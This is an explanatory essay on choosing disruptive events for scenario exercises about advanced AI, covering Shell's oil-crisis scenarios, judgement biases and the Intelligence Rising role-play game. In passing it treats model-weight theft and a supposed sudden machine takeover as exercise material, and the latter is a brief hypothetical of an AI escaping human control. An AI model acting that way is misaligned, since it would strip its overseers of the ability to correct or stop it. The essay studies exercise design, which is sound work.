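# Choosing Shocks for Scenarios about Advanced AI

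## What scenario exercises are and where shocks enter them

A scenario exercise is a structured way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast. Its designers describe a course of events that could happen, then ask other people to study it or to make decisions as if it were happening. Armed forces, oil companies and emergency services have run such exercises for decades. More recently, researchers and governments have used them for advanced AI, which has little history to learn from.

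One AI exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of a session researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team picks two policy actions without knowing what the others have picked, and divides its research effort among possible AI technologies. The facilitator running the game then decides what those choices lead to. Between September 2020 and July 2024, facilitators ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

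If teams need half an hour to absorb a disruptive event, argue about it and respond, and also need some turns in which nothing goes wrong, the exercise has room for only three or four such events. The designer has to choose them from many possibilities. Thieves could copy a model. A market crash could cut off the money for data centres. A power grid could fail without anyone being able to tell whether an AI system caused it. A court could order a company to switch off its main product.

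Other AI exercises face the same problem in different forms. The research organisation RAND runs the Day After exercises, in which participants act as senior officials dealing with an AI crisis. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five written scenarios about AI in 2030. *AI 2027*, from the non-profit AI Futures Project, is a single detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings.

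### The basic terms

Put simply, a *scenario* is a described course of events that could happen, which people use to prepare for the future without predicting it. In one example, by 2030 AI systems do most of the research at the companies that build them, and two rival governments each try to bring those companies under control. Writers on the subject disagree about how to define the term. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) found more than two dozen definitions and settled on a loose one that covers both a picture of some future state and the story of how it comes about. *Looking back on looking forward* (European Environment Agency, 2009) adds that the picture should inform a policy debate.

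The *baseline* is the future the designers or participants expect if nothing disruptive happens. For many people that would be a somewhat better model every few months, with regulators a year or so behind. A *driver* is a factor whose possible values distinguish one future from another. The speed of AI progress is the obvious example, since a world where progress keeps accelerating soon looks very different from one where it stalls.

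A *shock* is an event in a scenario that disrupts the baseline and forces a decision or a change of assumptions. For example, thieves might copy the weights of a leading model, which are the learned numbers that anyone with enough computers can use to run it. A *wild card* is a shock that people judge unlikely but very consequential, such as an earthquake that wrecks the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

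In a *tabletop exercise* such as Intelligence Rising, participants, usually in assigned roles, talk through their responses to an unfolding scenario while a facilitator keeps it moving. An *inject* is a piece of information or an event that the facilitator introduces along the way. For example, in the second hour the facilitator might inform the American team, in a one-page memo, that stolen model weights have turned up on a foreign server. The theft is the shock, and the memo is the inject that conveys it. One shock can arrive through several injects (a rumour, a denial, then proof), and some injects, such as a routine market report, carry no shock.

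*Plausibility* is the judgement that an event could happen through a credible chain of causes. The theft is plausible if the designer can explain each step: an attacker steals an engineer's login, copies the files over several weeks, and the company's monitoring misses the traffic. A plausible event can still be unlikely. Someone who accepts every step may still put the chance of the whole theft at one in fifty.

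### What Shell's planners wrote before the oil embargo

Histories of scenario planning nearly always go back to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, writing about AI, also cite it as the firm that used scenarios to outperform its rivals in the 1973 oil crisis. The planners' own account is more modest than the popular version, in which Shell saw the crisis coming, and designers of shocks can learn more from it.

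In the late 1960s Shell planned with a computer system that projected the business six years ahead. The best-known inside account of what replaced it is *Scenarios* (1985) by Pierre Wack, the economist who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. Wack recalled that managers had built the system for a world of "more of the same". But the company's separate long-range studies indicated that spare production capacity would soon run out, the market would turn in the sellers' favour, and the producers around the Gulf would have reasons to hold down output.

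In 1971 the planners wrote four scenarios. They called Scenario I "surprise-free" and took it almost entirely from the old system, with oil demand growing steadily and supply rising to meet it. Even in this scenario, they expected the producing countries to raise their tax on each barrel in 1975, when the Tehran agreement that fixed it came up for renegotiation. The other three scenarios varied the obvious uncertainties: a tripled tax, slow economic growth, and a swing to coal and nuclear power. Wack thought a surprise-free scenario rarely comes true but should be included, because managers who cannot find their own outlook in the set will reject all of it. The 1971 set still failed, because top management could not see what to do with it.

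The planners then asked, country by country, why a producer would want to pump more. Iran's reserves would shrink quickly relative to its output, so it had a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher volume. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would keep its value better than money in a bank. No country had both very large reserves and a use for all the income. So no producer had a motive to pump the oil that consumers were counting on, even though the oil existed.

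The scenarios that followed in September 1972 fell into two families. In the A family, a supply disruption comes with the 1975 renegotiation, and the versions differ in whether markets, governments or nobody solves it. In the B family, there is enough oil. The planners wrote B mainly to show how many unlikely assumptions it required. One version, the "three miracles", needed exploration to succeed in every oil province at once, when Shell's own staff gave each province separately a 30% chance. It also needed producers who were happy to deplete their only asset, and a decade or more without a war, an accident or a jump in demand, since no spare capacity would be left to cover one. According to Wack, top managers paid attention because B undermined the assumptions they had relied on. The shock in the A family was persuasive because the planners had examined the baseline closely.

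The planners fell furthest short on prices. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in the memoir *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the scenario book of January 1973 had no oil price above $6.15 a barrel, even in the case titled "Energy Crisis". A paper in May 1973 warned more bluntly of a threat to the industrialised world, though its writers conceded that they had made "an extreme assumption". That October, Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel. Arab producers imposed an embargo and cut output, and the price of oil quadrupled, from $4 to $16 according to Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023) in *Case study*.

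The planners had therefore understood the producers' motives and the direction of the change. But their 1972 scenarios put the disruption about two years too late and the price far too low. They also left out the trigger. As *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out, Shell's scenarios dealt with producer revenues and oil supply, not war. This omission mattered less than it might seem, because a company that has prepared for producers holding back oil is partly prepared whatever the trigger. Similarly, the designer of a scenario about a stolen AI model can work out who would gain from the theft and how weak the security is without specifying the thief or the date.

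Wack's article reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them, and that the rest followed only after the embargo. Shell (2013) makes a stronger claim in an anniversary book, writing that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it." Wack does make large claims for a later set, the "Rapids" scenarios of 1973, in which the planners treated the disruption as certain and warned exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions.

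The dating of that set is disputed. Jefferson traces the term "the Rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the war. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history based on the scenario archives, writes that the planners started on the Rapids in 1971. Wilkinson and Kupers, two former Shell insiders who interviewed nearly all the surviving veterans, list in *Living in the Futures* (2013) six scenarios from January 1973 and two more, about an energy shortage, from nine months later, around when the war broke out. Some of the work that reads as foresight may therefore date from the weeks around the outbreak or after it. Andersson writes of "hyperbole" and "mythologization". The early scenarios were a means of persuasion as well as of learning, since, according to Andersson, they also went to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the producers'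 cartel.

It is unclear how much of Shell's later success the scenarios explain. The clearest case in their favour is refining. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, wanted to build expensive plants to crack heavy fuel oil into lighter products such as petrol. Customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas, but not petrol. Cabanes and colleagues describe the scenarios as support for an idea Choufoer already had, and the plan became extremely profitable when oil prices jumped. The scenario work also encouraged a bad investment. Jefferson relates that Shell bought half of a reactor company in 1973 because it expected higher oil prices to favour nuclear power, then sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit.

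None of these accounts compares Shell with a similar company that made similar investments without scenarios, which a claim about performance would need. The European Environment Agency remarked that people often cite a few "classic" corporate stories as proof of the method's benefits, but that compelling evidence for the larger claims is scarce. Shell now calls its scenarios "one of many inputs" to strategy. It seems fair to say that the scenarios supported one good plan and one poor one, and gave Shell a common way of talking about the crisis once it came.

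### One stolen model, four designs

Wack wanted to change how managers pictured their market. Sponsors of other exercises have different aims, and the aim determines what a shock should look like. In 2020 Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer and researcher at RAND, sorted policy games into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise as system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. The theft of a model's weights could appear in any of these, but its form would differ from one type to another.

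A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop, so the designer should specify little beyond the shock itself. For example, the facilitator announces that somebody has copied a model's weights and asks the experts what happens next, and why. One expert might expect the thieves to have the model running within a week, while another thinks they lack the computers for it. The game is meant to reveal disagreements like this, and the designer would lose them by scripting the consequences in advance.

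A designer who wants to find out whether a condition changes people's decisions needs to run an alternative conditions game with several groups. Half the groups might learn that a foreign intelligence service took the weights, and the other half that the culprit is unknown. Everything else has to match, including the rest of the memo's wording and the minute it arrives. If a facilitator improvises a second crisis for one group because the discussion is flagging, the comparison is ruined.

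Innovation games are for finding options that nobody has proposed yet, so the shock has to rule out the familiar ones. In a scenario about stolen model weights, participants will rely on the police if the thief can still be arrested and the only copy recovered. But if the weights are already on thousands of private computers around the world, recovery is hopeless and the group has to find other ways to limit the damage, perhaps by controlling the computers that run large models or by speeding up defences against the most likely misuse.

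In an evaluation game, somebody judges the participants' actions against a standard, which has to exist before the designer introduces the theft. For example, a company might have a written plan under which staff cut off outside access within an hour and notify the government within a day. The designer then gives every team the same evidence, enough for a competent team to recognise the breach, and scores what they do. An event with no agreed good response would make a poor test, even if the session was engaging.

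Sponsors often start without having chosen among these uses. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a guide for officials who commission games, warns that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Games can also be used to teach, a use outside Bartels's scheme and the main purpose for which Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising. A teaching game can succeed with an event from which an expert would learn nothing new.

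Nothing in the four designs supports picking events for their surprise. If a meteorite flattened the world's largest data centre, participants would be astonished, but they would handle it like any other long outage, and no decision about AI would change. A four-month delay in a chip delivery is much less surprising, yet it could force a company to choose between training its next model and serving its existing customers. Surprise also depends on the audience, since a theft that shocks a minister may be an ordinary worry for a security engineer. A surprise is useful when it exposes an assumption behind a real decision, as the three miracles did at Shell. A designer can test for this by asking what participants would do differently with the event in the scenario than without it, and should replace the event if the answer is nothing.

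### The usual criteria

Practitioners largely agree on what a scenario needs, and Abdelwahed and colleagues compile these criteria to automate scenario writing. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it can happen, but planners do not rank the scenarios in a set by likelihood. It should be internally consistent, so governments cannot have halted all AI training in a story where companies double their spending on it. It should be relevant to a decision its audience faces, and it should challenge what the organisation conventionally expects. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure and not just vary a single base case, for example by moving the same theft to a different month.

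Other lists of criteria are longer. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that also scored the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies on transparency and creativity, and added comparability so that investors could compare firms' scenarios. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they built their scenarios or what they assumed.

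The criteria conflict in practice, because relevant material tends to be familiar and challenging material tends to be ignored. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Wack compared the job to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be in front of the fish but close enough to reach. In the 1980s Shell's top managers largely ignored scenarios about global growth and shifts of power, and the planners responded with long interviews to find out what worried the managers. It is also hard to keep the scenarios in a set different from one another. When Shell issued three scenarios at a time, managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the company usually issued two.

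Plausibility causes the most trouble because someone has to judge it. Wack at first accepted any scenario that the team could not rule out by logic, and ended up with too many to use. A stricter judge can exclude too much. Chermack and colleagues describe how a planning team at NASA's Johnson Space Center, the home of American human spaceflight, wrote three scenarios that accounted for emerging commercial and foreign space capabilities. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them and wrote their own, which were closer to what the centre had always done. Many of those leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, but in 2020 a private company, SpaceX, carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

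## Habits of judgement that favour familiar shocks

The NASA leaders who thought commercial spaceflight unrealistic rejected it as a group, but many of them had probably made up their minds long before the retreat. People who choose shocks for AI scenarios also rely on a private sense of what could happen, and they discard many events before colleagues or a sponsor hear of them. Psychologists have studied the mental shortcuts behind such judgements, called *heuristics*, for about fifty years. These shortcuts work well enough in daily life, but they produce predictable errors, several of which favour events that everybody already has in mind.

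### Availability and the pull of the past

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is the *availability* heuristic. Common things are usually easy to recall, but so are things that were recently in the news.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated the effect with words. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every "ing" word also has "n" as its sixth letter, so the "ing" words cannot be more numerous. But the median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the others. It is easier to recall words by their ending than by their sixth letter. Students given a minute to list examples produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words and only 2.9 of the others.

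Participants in an AI exercise can make the same mistake about how a model's weights might leave the company that trained them. Theft by foreign spies comes to mind at once, but it takes more effort to think of an employee uploading the files to the wrong server, or a bankrupt firm's creditors selling them. Someone who judges risk by the examples that come to mind may treat spying as nearly the whole risk and choose it for the exercise. In *The Rise of the Futurists* (2020), Montgomery and Nelson warn that availability can keep defence planners focused on existing machine-learning systems at the expense of newer and more disruptive uses.

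A related habit is to assume that the past contains every kind of harm that could occur, and the worst of each kind. Nassim Taleb named this the Lucretius problem, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The paper compares AI with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver at least knows what liver damage looks like. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for advanced AI. The paper therefore divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has yet imagined. A designer who works from past incidents uses only the observed ones.

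Institutions can force people to consider unfamiliar shocks. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over central Atlanta, although no city has suffered such an attack. The request specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so an insurer cannot dismiss the event because it has never happened.

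### Anchoring on the first number or story

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from whatever figure or idea is at hand and adjust too little. The starting point can come from someone else or from a person's own thoughts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of the men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and then what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure cannot exceed the first, but 65% of the students made it higher, and their estimates of it averaged 45%.

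The students may have misread the question as asking how many of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, but misreading alone does not account for the 45%. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group exactly that question, the average answer was 59%. They propose that the students thought of the strong link between age and heart attacks, and that the higher figure for men over 55 raised their answer.

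In an AI exercise, the anchor is often the opening scenario. If superhuman AI arrives in 2030 in that scenario, participants who disagree may suggest 2029 or 2032, even if their unprompted guess would have been 2045. The shocks they suggest will then fit a world of about 2030.

There is some evidence that a single scenario moves experts in this way. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding what to build over the next 30 years. At an ocean port, experts judged 15 investments, spent a morning on one randomly assigned scenario, and then judged the investments again. They changed 71% of their judgements, with 63% of the changes favouring the investment when it was useful in their scenario and 69% going against it when it was wasteful.

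The experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so these figures partly measure how consistent the experts were with themselves. Phadnis and colleagues also explain the shift differently, suggesting that a scenario gives people new reasons for or against a project. Under either explanation, a designer who shows participants one future and then asks what might disrupt it will get answers shaped by that future.

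### Representativeness and the conjunction fallacy

People also judge how likely something is by how well it fits a type, which psychologists call *representativeness*. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has marched against nuclear power. They asked 88 students how closely she resembled the typical member of several groups, and 85% placed her closest to active feminists, then to bank tellers who are active feminists, then to bank tellers. That ranking is reasonable for resemblance. But when other students ranked how likely she was to belong to each group, the great majority also put feminist bank teller above bank teller. That ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

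A shock can seem more likely than it is because it matches people's picture of an AI disaster. A machine seizing control of missiles fits that picture better than a hospital network failing because two scheduling agents keep cancelling each other's bookings, but this is not evidence that the hospital failure is less likely.

The error about Linda is a *conjunction fallacy*. For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen cannot exceed the probability that B happens, because B happens in every case where both do. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

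Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals break this rule by questioning 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended in that year. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, which ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

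No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them knowingly contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have given the second group a cause they had not considered, and it is sensible to raise an estimate on learning of a credible cause. If so, the first group's estimate was too low because they had not imagined that cause. Whether or not the second group made an error, the practical consequence is that people take an event more seriously once somebody attaches a cause to it.

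Like a cause, a motive can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. Among students shown the statement that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. Among others shown the statement that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The longer statement is less probable because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. A motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to people at once. If a scenario designer writes that an AI company hid an accident "to protect its stock market listing", the added motive makes the story more convincing but less probable.

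The loss of probability grows quickly over a whole story. Suppose an intruder (1) steals an engineer's login, (2) reaches the servers that hold a model's weights, (3) copies them unnoticed, (4) finds enough computers to run the model, and (5) uses it to shut down a power grid. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. Most readers would accept every step. The chance of the whole story is

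0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. It has already fallen to 49% after the second step and 34% after the third. Shell's planners relied on the same logic to discredit their "three miracles" scenario.

People who follow a story tend to judge each step separately, so five likely steps make the whole story seem likely. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Tversky and Kahneman note that scenarios make an outcome reached by a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. If a grid could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%, more than twice that of the burglary, even though no single route would make much of a story.

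Scenarios still need detail, because participants cannot respond to a failure that happens "by some means or other". The same article acknowledges that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. The mistake is to judge a scenario's probability by how persuasive the finished story is.

### Hindsight

*Hindsight bias* is the difficulty people have in remembering what they believed before they knew the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied it during an almost 20-year project on political forecasting that led to his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's notes on the book, experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock could then compare these written scores with the experts' later memories. According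 to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, experts recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate.

If a leading AI company's model weights are stolen next year, many designers of AI exercises will remember having expected it. They may conclude that their way of choosing shocks works and put another theft in the next exercise. They may also forget the events they had dismissed, which could teach them the most about their blind spots. A dated list of rejected shocks, with the reasons for each rejection, would preserve that information. Such information is hard to reconstruct later, as the uncertain dating of Shell's Rapids scenarios shows.

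### When probabilities add up to 158%

Tetlock also tested how scenario exercises affect experts' probability estimates. Consultants often sell these exercises as a cure for overconfidence because they make clients imagine futures other than the one they expect. Tetlock had experts work through various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account for Econlib (2006), each expert's probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes has to happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

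Each branch had become more believable as the experts filled it in. For example, Quebec secedes, and then the isolated Maritime provinces try to stay close to Ontario while Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. An expert absorbed in that sequence finds it hard to keep the alternatives in mind and does not lower their probabilities. If an expert's probabilities add up to 158%, a branch given 30% falls to about 19% when they are scaled to total 100%.

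The exercise also led people to raise their probabilities for things that did not happen, although LeCompte describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited. It most affected the experts who normally forecast best. Tetlock calls them foxes, meaning people who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory, were less affected because they scoffed at the odd possibilities. When Tetlock pointed out the contradictions, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative odds they had formed during the exercise.

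The inflation in probability estimates was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and it grew with the amount of detail. Shocks always involve change and are usually described in detail, so a team of open-minded AI specialists who spend a day discussing five disasters could well come to overestimate the odds of all five.

### Why other studies found benefits

Other experiments have found more favourable results for scenarios. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share and give a confidence range around each figure. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less sure of themselves. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, the study had no control group.

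*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as a gain or as a loss. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated that quality themselves. In the business simulation used in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players who analysed several scenarios were better at giving up a strategy that had stopped working.

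These results are compatible with Tetlock's because the researchers measured different things. Scenario work makes people give more weight to possibilities they had neglected. This helps a manager who is certain that profits will be between 9% and 10%, because it widens the range. But if an expert has already spread 100% sensibly over the possible outcomes, the extra weight raises the total to 158%. A wider range also doesn't prove that forecasts have improved, because a range can become too wide. Framing and flexibility are separate measures, and people may choose more sensibly among options while holding probabilities that make no sense.

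The effect of scenarios on confidence is unsettled. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 people read one scenario, two or none before forecasting up to fifty years ahead. Reading scenarios made people more confident, whether they read one or two. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change. At the port, average confidence was 81% both before the workshop and after the experts had considered all the scenarios. In their third workshop, at a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. That workshop also lacked a control group, but exercises should aim for this kind of change in what experts would do.

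The evidence so far supports using scenarios to find neglected possibilities and test decisions, but counts against using them to estimate how likely an event is.

### Rejecting the strange and overrating the vivid

People choosing shocks can wrongly dismiss an event that is strange but possible, usually by treating its small probability as zero. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the FBI and the American aviation regulator, which had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely.

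People can also give a frightening or memorable event far more attention than its probability warrants. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for that case encouraged hair-trigger alerts and fast decision-making, which made an accidental war more likely. AI exercises could repeat the mistake. If every exercise features a sudden takeover by a machine, officials will rehearse shutting a system down within minutes, and may never consider one that a country's banks depend on and that nobody dares to switch off.

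Correcting one error of judgement can lead to the opposite error. Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to rewrite the future as little as possible and to avoid machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. This restrains fantasy, but it will also exclude events that are on their way, because new methods in this field can spread within a few years. Tetlock, in a talk published by Edge, compares good forecasting to riding a bicycle, because the forecaster must always balance one error against its opposite. For example, American officials were slow to notice the split between China and the Soviet Union, while observers who saw the crowds in Moscow in early 2012 were too quick to conclude that Putin was finished.

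A designer therefore needs to know which error participants are making. If they call an event absurd, the designer can ask which step could not happen. If an event captivates them, it helps to describe only its outcome and ask whether they still find it likely.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy researchers have tested is to change the question. In the health survey, the share of students who made the conjunction error fell from 65% to 31% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the question asked about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies, and Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is somewhat sympathetic to this approach. But thinking in frequencies is harder with a unique event. A designer can ask participants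 to imagine 100 companies with the same security and estimate how many would lose their model weights within five years, but there aren't 100 such companies to count.

Training improves forecasts a little. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave volunteers less than an hour of instruction a year during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. Some of them learned to develop scenarios, and according to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, that course taught them to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Evidently, people can use scenarios and still forecast well if they check that their probabilities add up, at least on questions whose answers are soon known.

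*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts compare the evidence against several rival explanations, did not make them more accurate. The largest gain came from correcting their answers afterwards. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, the mean error fell by 61%. An exercise team could do the same with a spreadsheet.

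LeCompte reports that imagining how history might have gone differently reduced experts' hindsight bias, moving their recalled forecasts part of the way back towards their real ones. It also brought back probabilities that added up to more than 100%, especially among foxes.

All these trials measured estimates or memories, not whether people went on to choose better shocks. Other advice has not been tested even that far. Montgomery and Nelson recommend spreading attention over many different scenarios and consulting experts on the technology. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write catastrophes and a separate group, working like insurance underwriters, to estimate their probability and cost, and they support this separation with a mathematical model. They also want the stories to be rich in causal detail, which gives the underwriters more to work with but also inflated the estimates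 in Istanbul. An experiment could test whether working independently protects the underwriters from this inflation, by giving half of them the full story and the other half only its outcome.

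## How participants, sponsors and shared stories narrow the range

The people who design, fund and play AI exercises often know one another, read the same papers and fear the same disasters, so their errors tend to add up rather than cancel out. This can produce *convergence*, in which different exercises, or different runs of the same one, arrive at the same few events and storylines. Convergence isn't always a fault, since groups may agree because they are right. Intelligence Rising, which the same three people ran 43 times with almost no change to the core rules, is a good case for studying the causes of convergence.

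### How the game works

The state teams in Intelligence Rising play the United States and China, and the company teams play firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Policy actions are open-ended, so a government might offer visas to AI researchers, nationalise a company or blockade Taiwan. The facilitator uses the scores to decide what happens.

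Research is more tightly structured. It follows a *technology tree*, a chart of which technologies a team must develop before it can attempt others. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, the tree has one lane for AI that models language and the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

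New products also trigger "concerns", harmful consequences that the designers wrote in advance and that players can try to limit. If nobody deals with these concerns, they lower a global stability score, which might start at 7 out of 10 and fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Teams may keep their policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then resolves them in private. Dice decide many of the other outcomes. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which teams rolled one die for each unit of "talent" they had assigned to a project. In later games, dice also helped decide American elections and cyberattacks. At the end, each team that had built the most advanced AI rolled dice to determine whether that AI was safe.

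### What kept happening

The study of the 43 games rests on the recollections of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who all helped design the game and write the paper. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form recounting what happened and rating how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, had featured, but they did so for 17 games (40%). A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had run no games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The three then listed recurring storylines separately and sorted their lists into clusters together.

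For the other 26 games, the facilitators had to rely on memory and, in some cases, a report written for the client. The paper therefore reports that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", and seldom gives a count. Dramatic endings are easier to remember than dull ones, and a question about espionage on a form will prompt people to recall it.

With that caution, some storylines clearly recurred. The theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Teams often stole in secret, and their victims discovered late in the game that they had lost their lead. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power, which gave the second bloc both a reason to steal and the means.

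Players also divided along national lines. The Chinese government and its company usually acted as one team, and their players spent most turns at the same table although nobody had told them to. American companies generally sided with the US government too, but they deceived it more often than the Chinese company deceived its own. When one bloc came close to reaching the most advanced AI, the other sometimes attacked to prevent that.

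Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop this AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade the island and seize its chip factories. The invasions set Western companies back and made the world less stable, but they only slowed AI progress.

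### The world, the rules or the people

The repetition may come from real-world pressures on governments and companies, from the rules of the game, or from stories that the players and facilitators bring with them.

The players' knowledge of the subject is some evidence that the patterns in the games reflect the real world. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this made the stories more realistic. They add that specialists in international relations would expect many of the patterns. But agreement among experts is weak evidence here, because a mistaken belief shared across the field would produce the same games as a correct one.

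The technology tree allows a better check, since we can compare it with real progress. The designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would take rapid progress seriously, and later found the pace surprisingly accurate. That supports the tree, but it is weak evidence about whether a real Chinese government would invade Taiwan for its chips.

The game's rules probably explain some of the storylines. The study lists slow, reactive government as a recurring pattern, with stability falling as a result. But it also explains that the game was designed so that companies race ahead and create concerns for governments to deal with, unless the governments act early. The players partly rediscovered what the designers had put in. The rules also encourage blocs, because a game with two governments and their national champions leaves few other alliances to form. Cyber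 power is one of the ways to win, so players collect it and then use it. Each party to a treaty is also asked in secret whether it will cheat, which reminds everyone that cheating is an option.

The project's early history seems to support this explanation. In its first two years, players chose their own roles, which included health officials, robotics companies, campaigners and the United Nations, and could do whatever they had time for. The topics that came up ranged from espionage and chip supply to religion, social robots and new social movements. Avin and colleagues struggled to identify patterns in these games and expected a more constrained version to make patterns easier to detect. But the games also differed in starting year, length and cast, so common storylines may have been present but hard to see.

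The designers cut some roles because their early experiments indicated that players who neither developed nor governed advanced AI had few options and rarely affected the outcome. This may also be true in the real world. But in those games the facilitator decided what a campaign group or a UN agency could achieve, so the finding may only reflect how much power the facilitators thought such groups had.

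The authors recruited groups of players by word of mouth, which brought in people already interested in AI risk. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement regard AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. Nearly half of the 43 games took place in Britain, and players tended to be younger, richer and better educated than most people. Existing facilitators recruited new ones through their professional networks. The authors acknowledge that facilitators who also designed the game pushed its stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly", and that the three's recollections were not independent because they regularly exchanged views.

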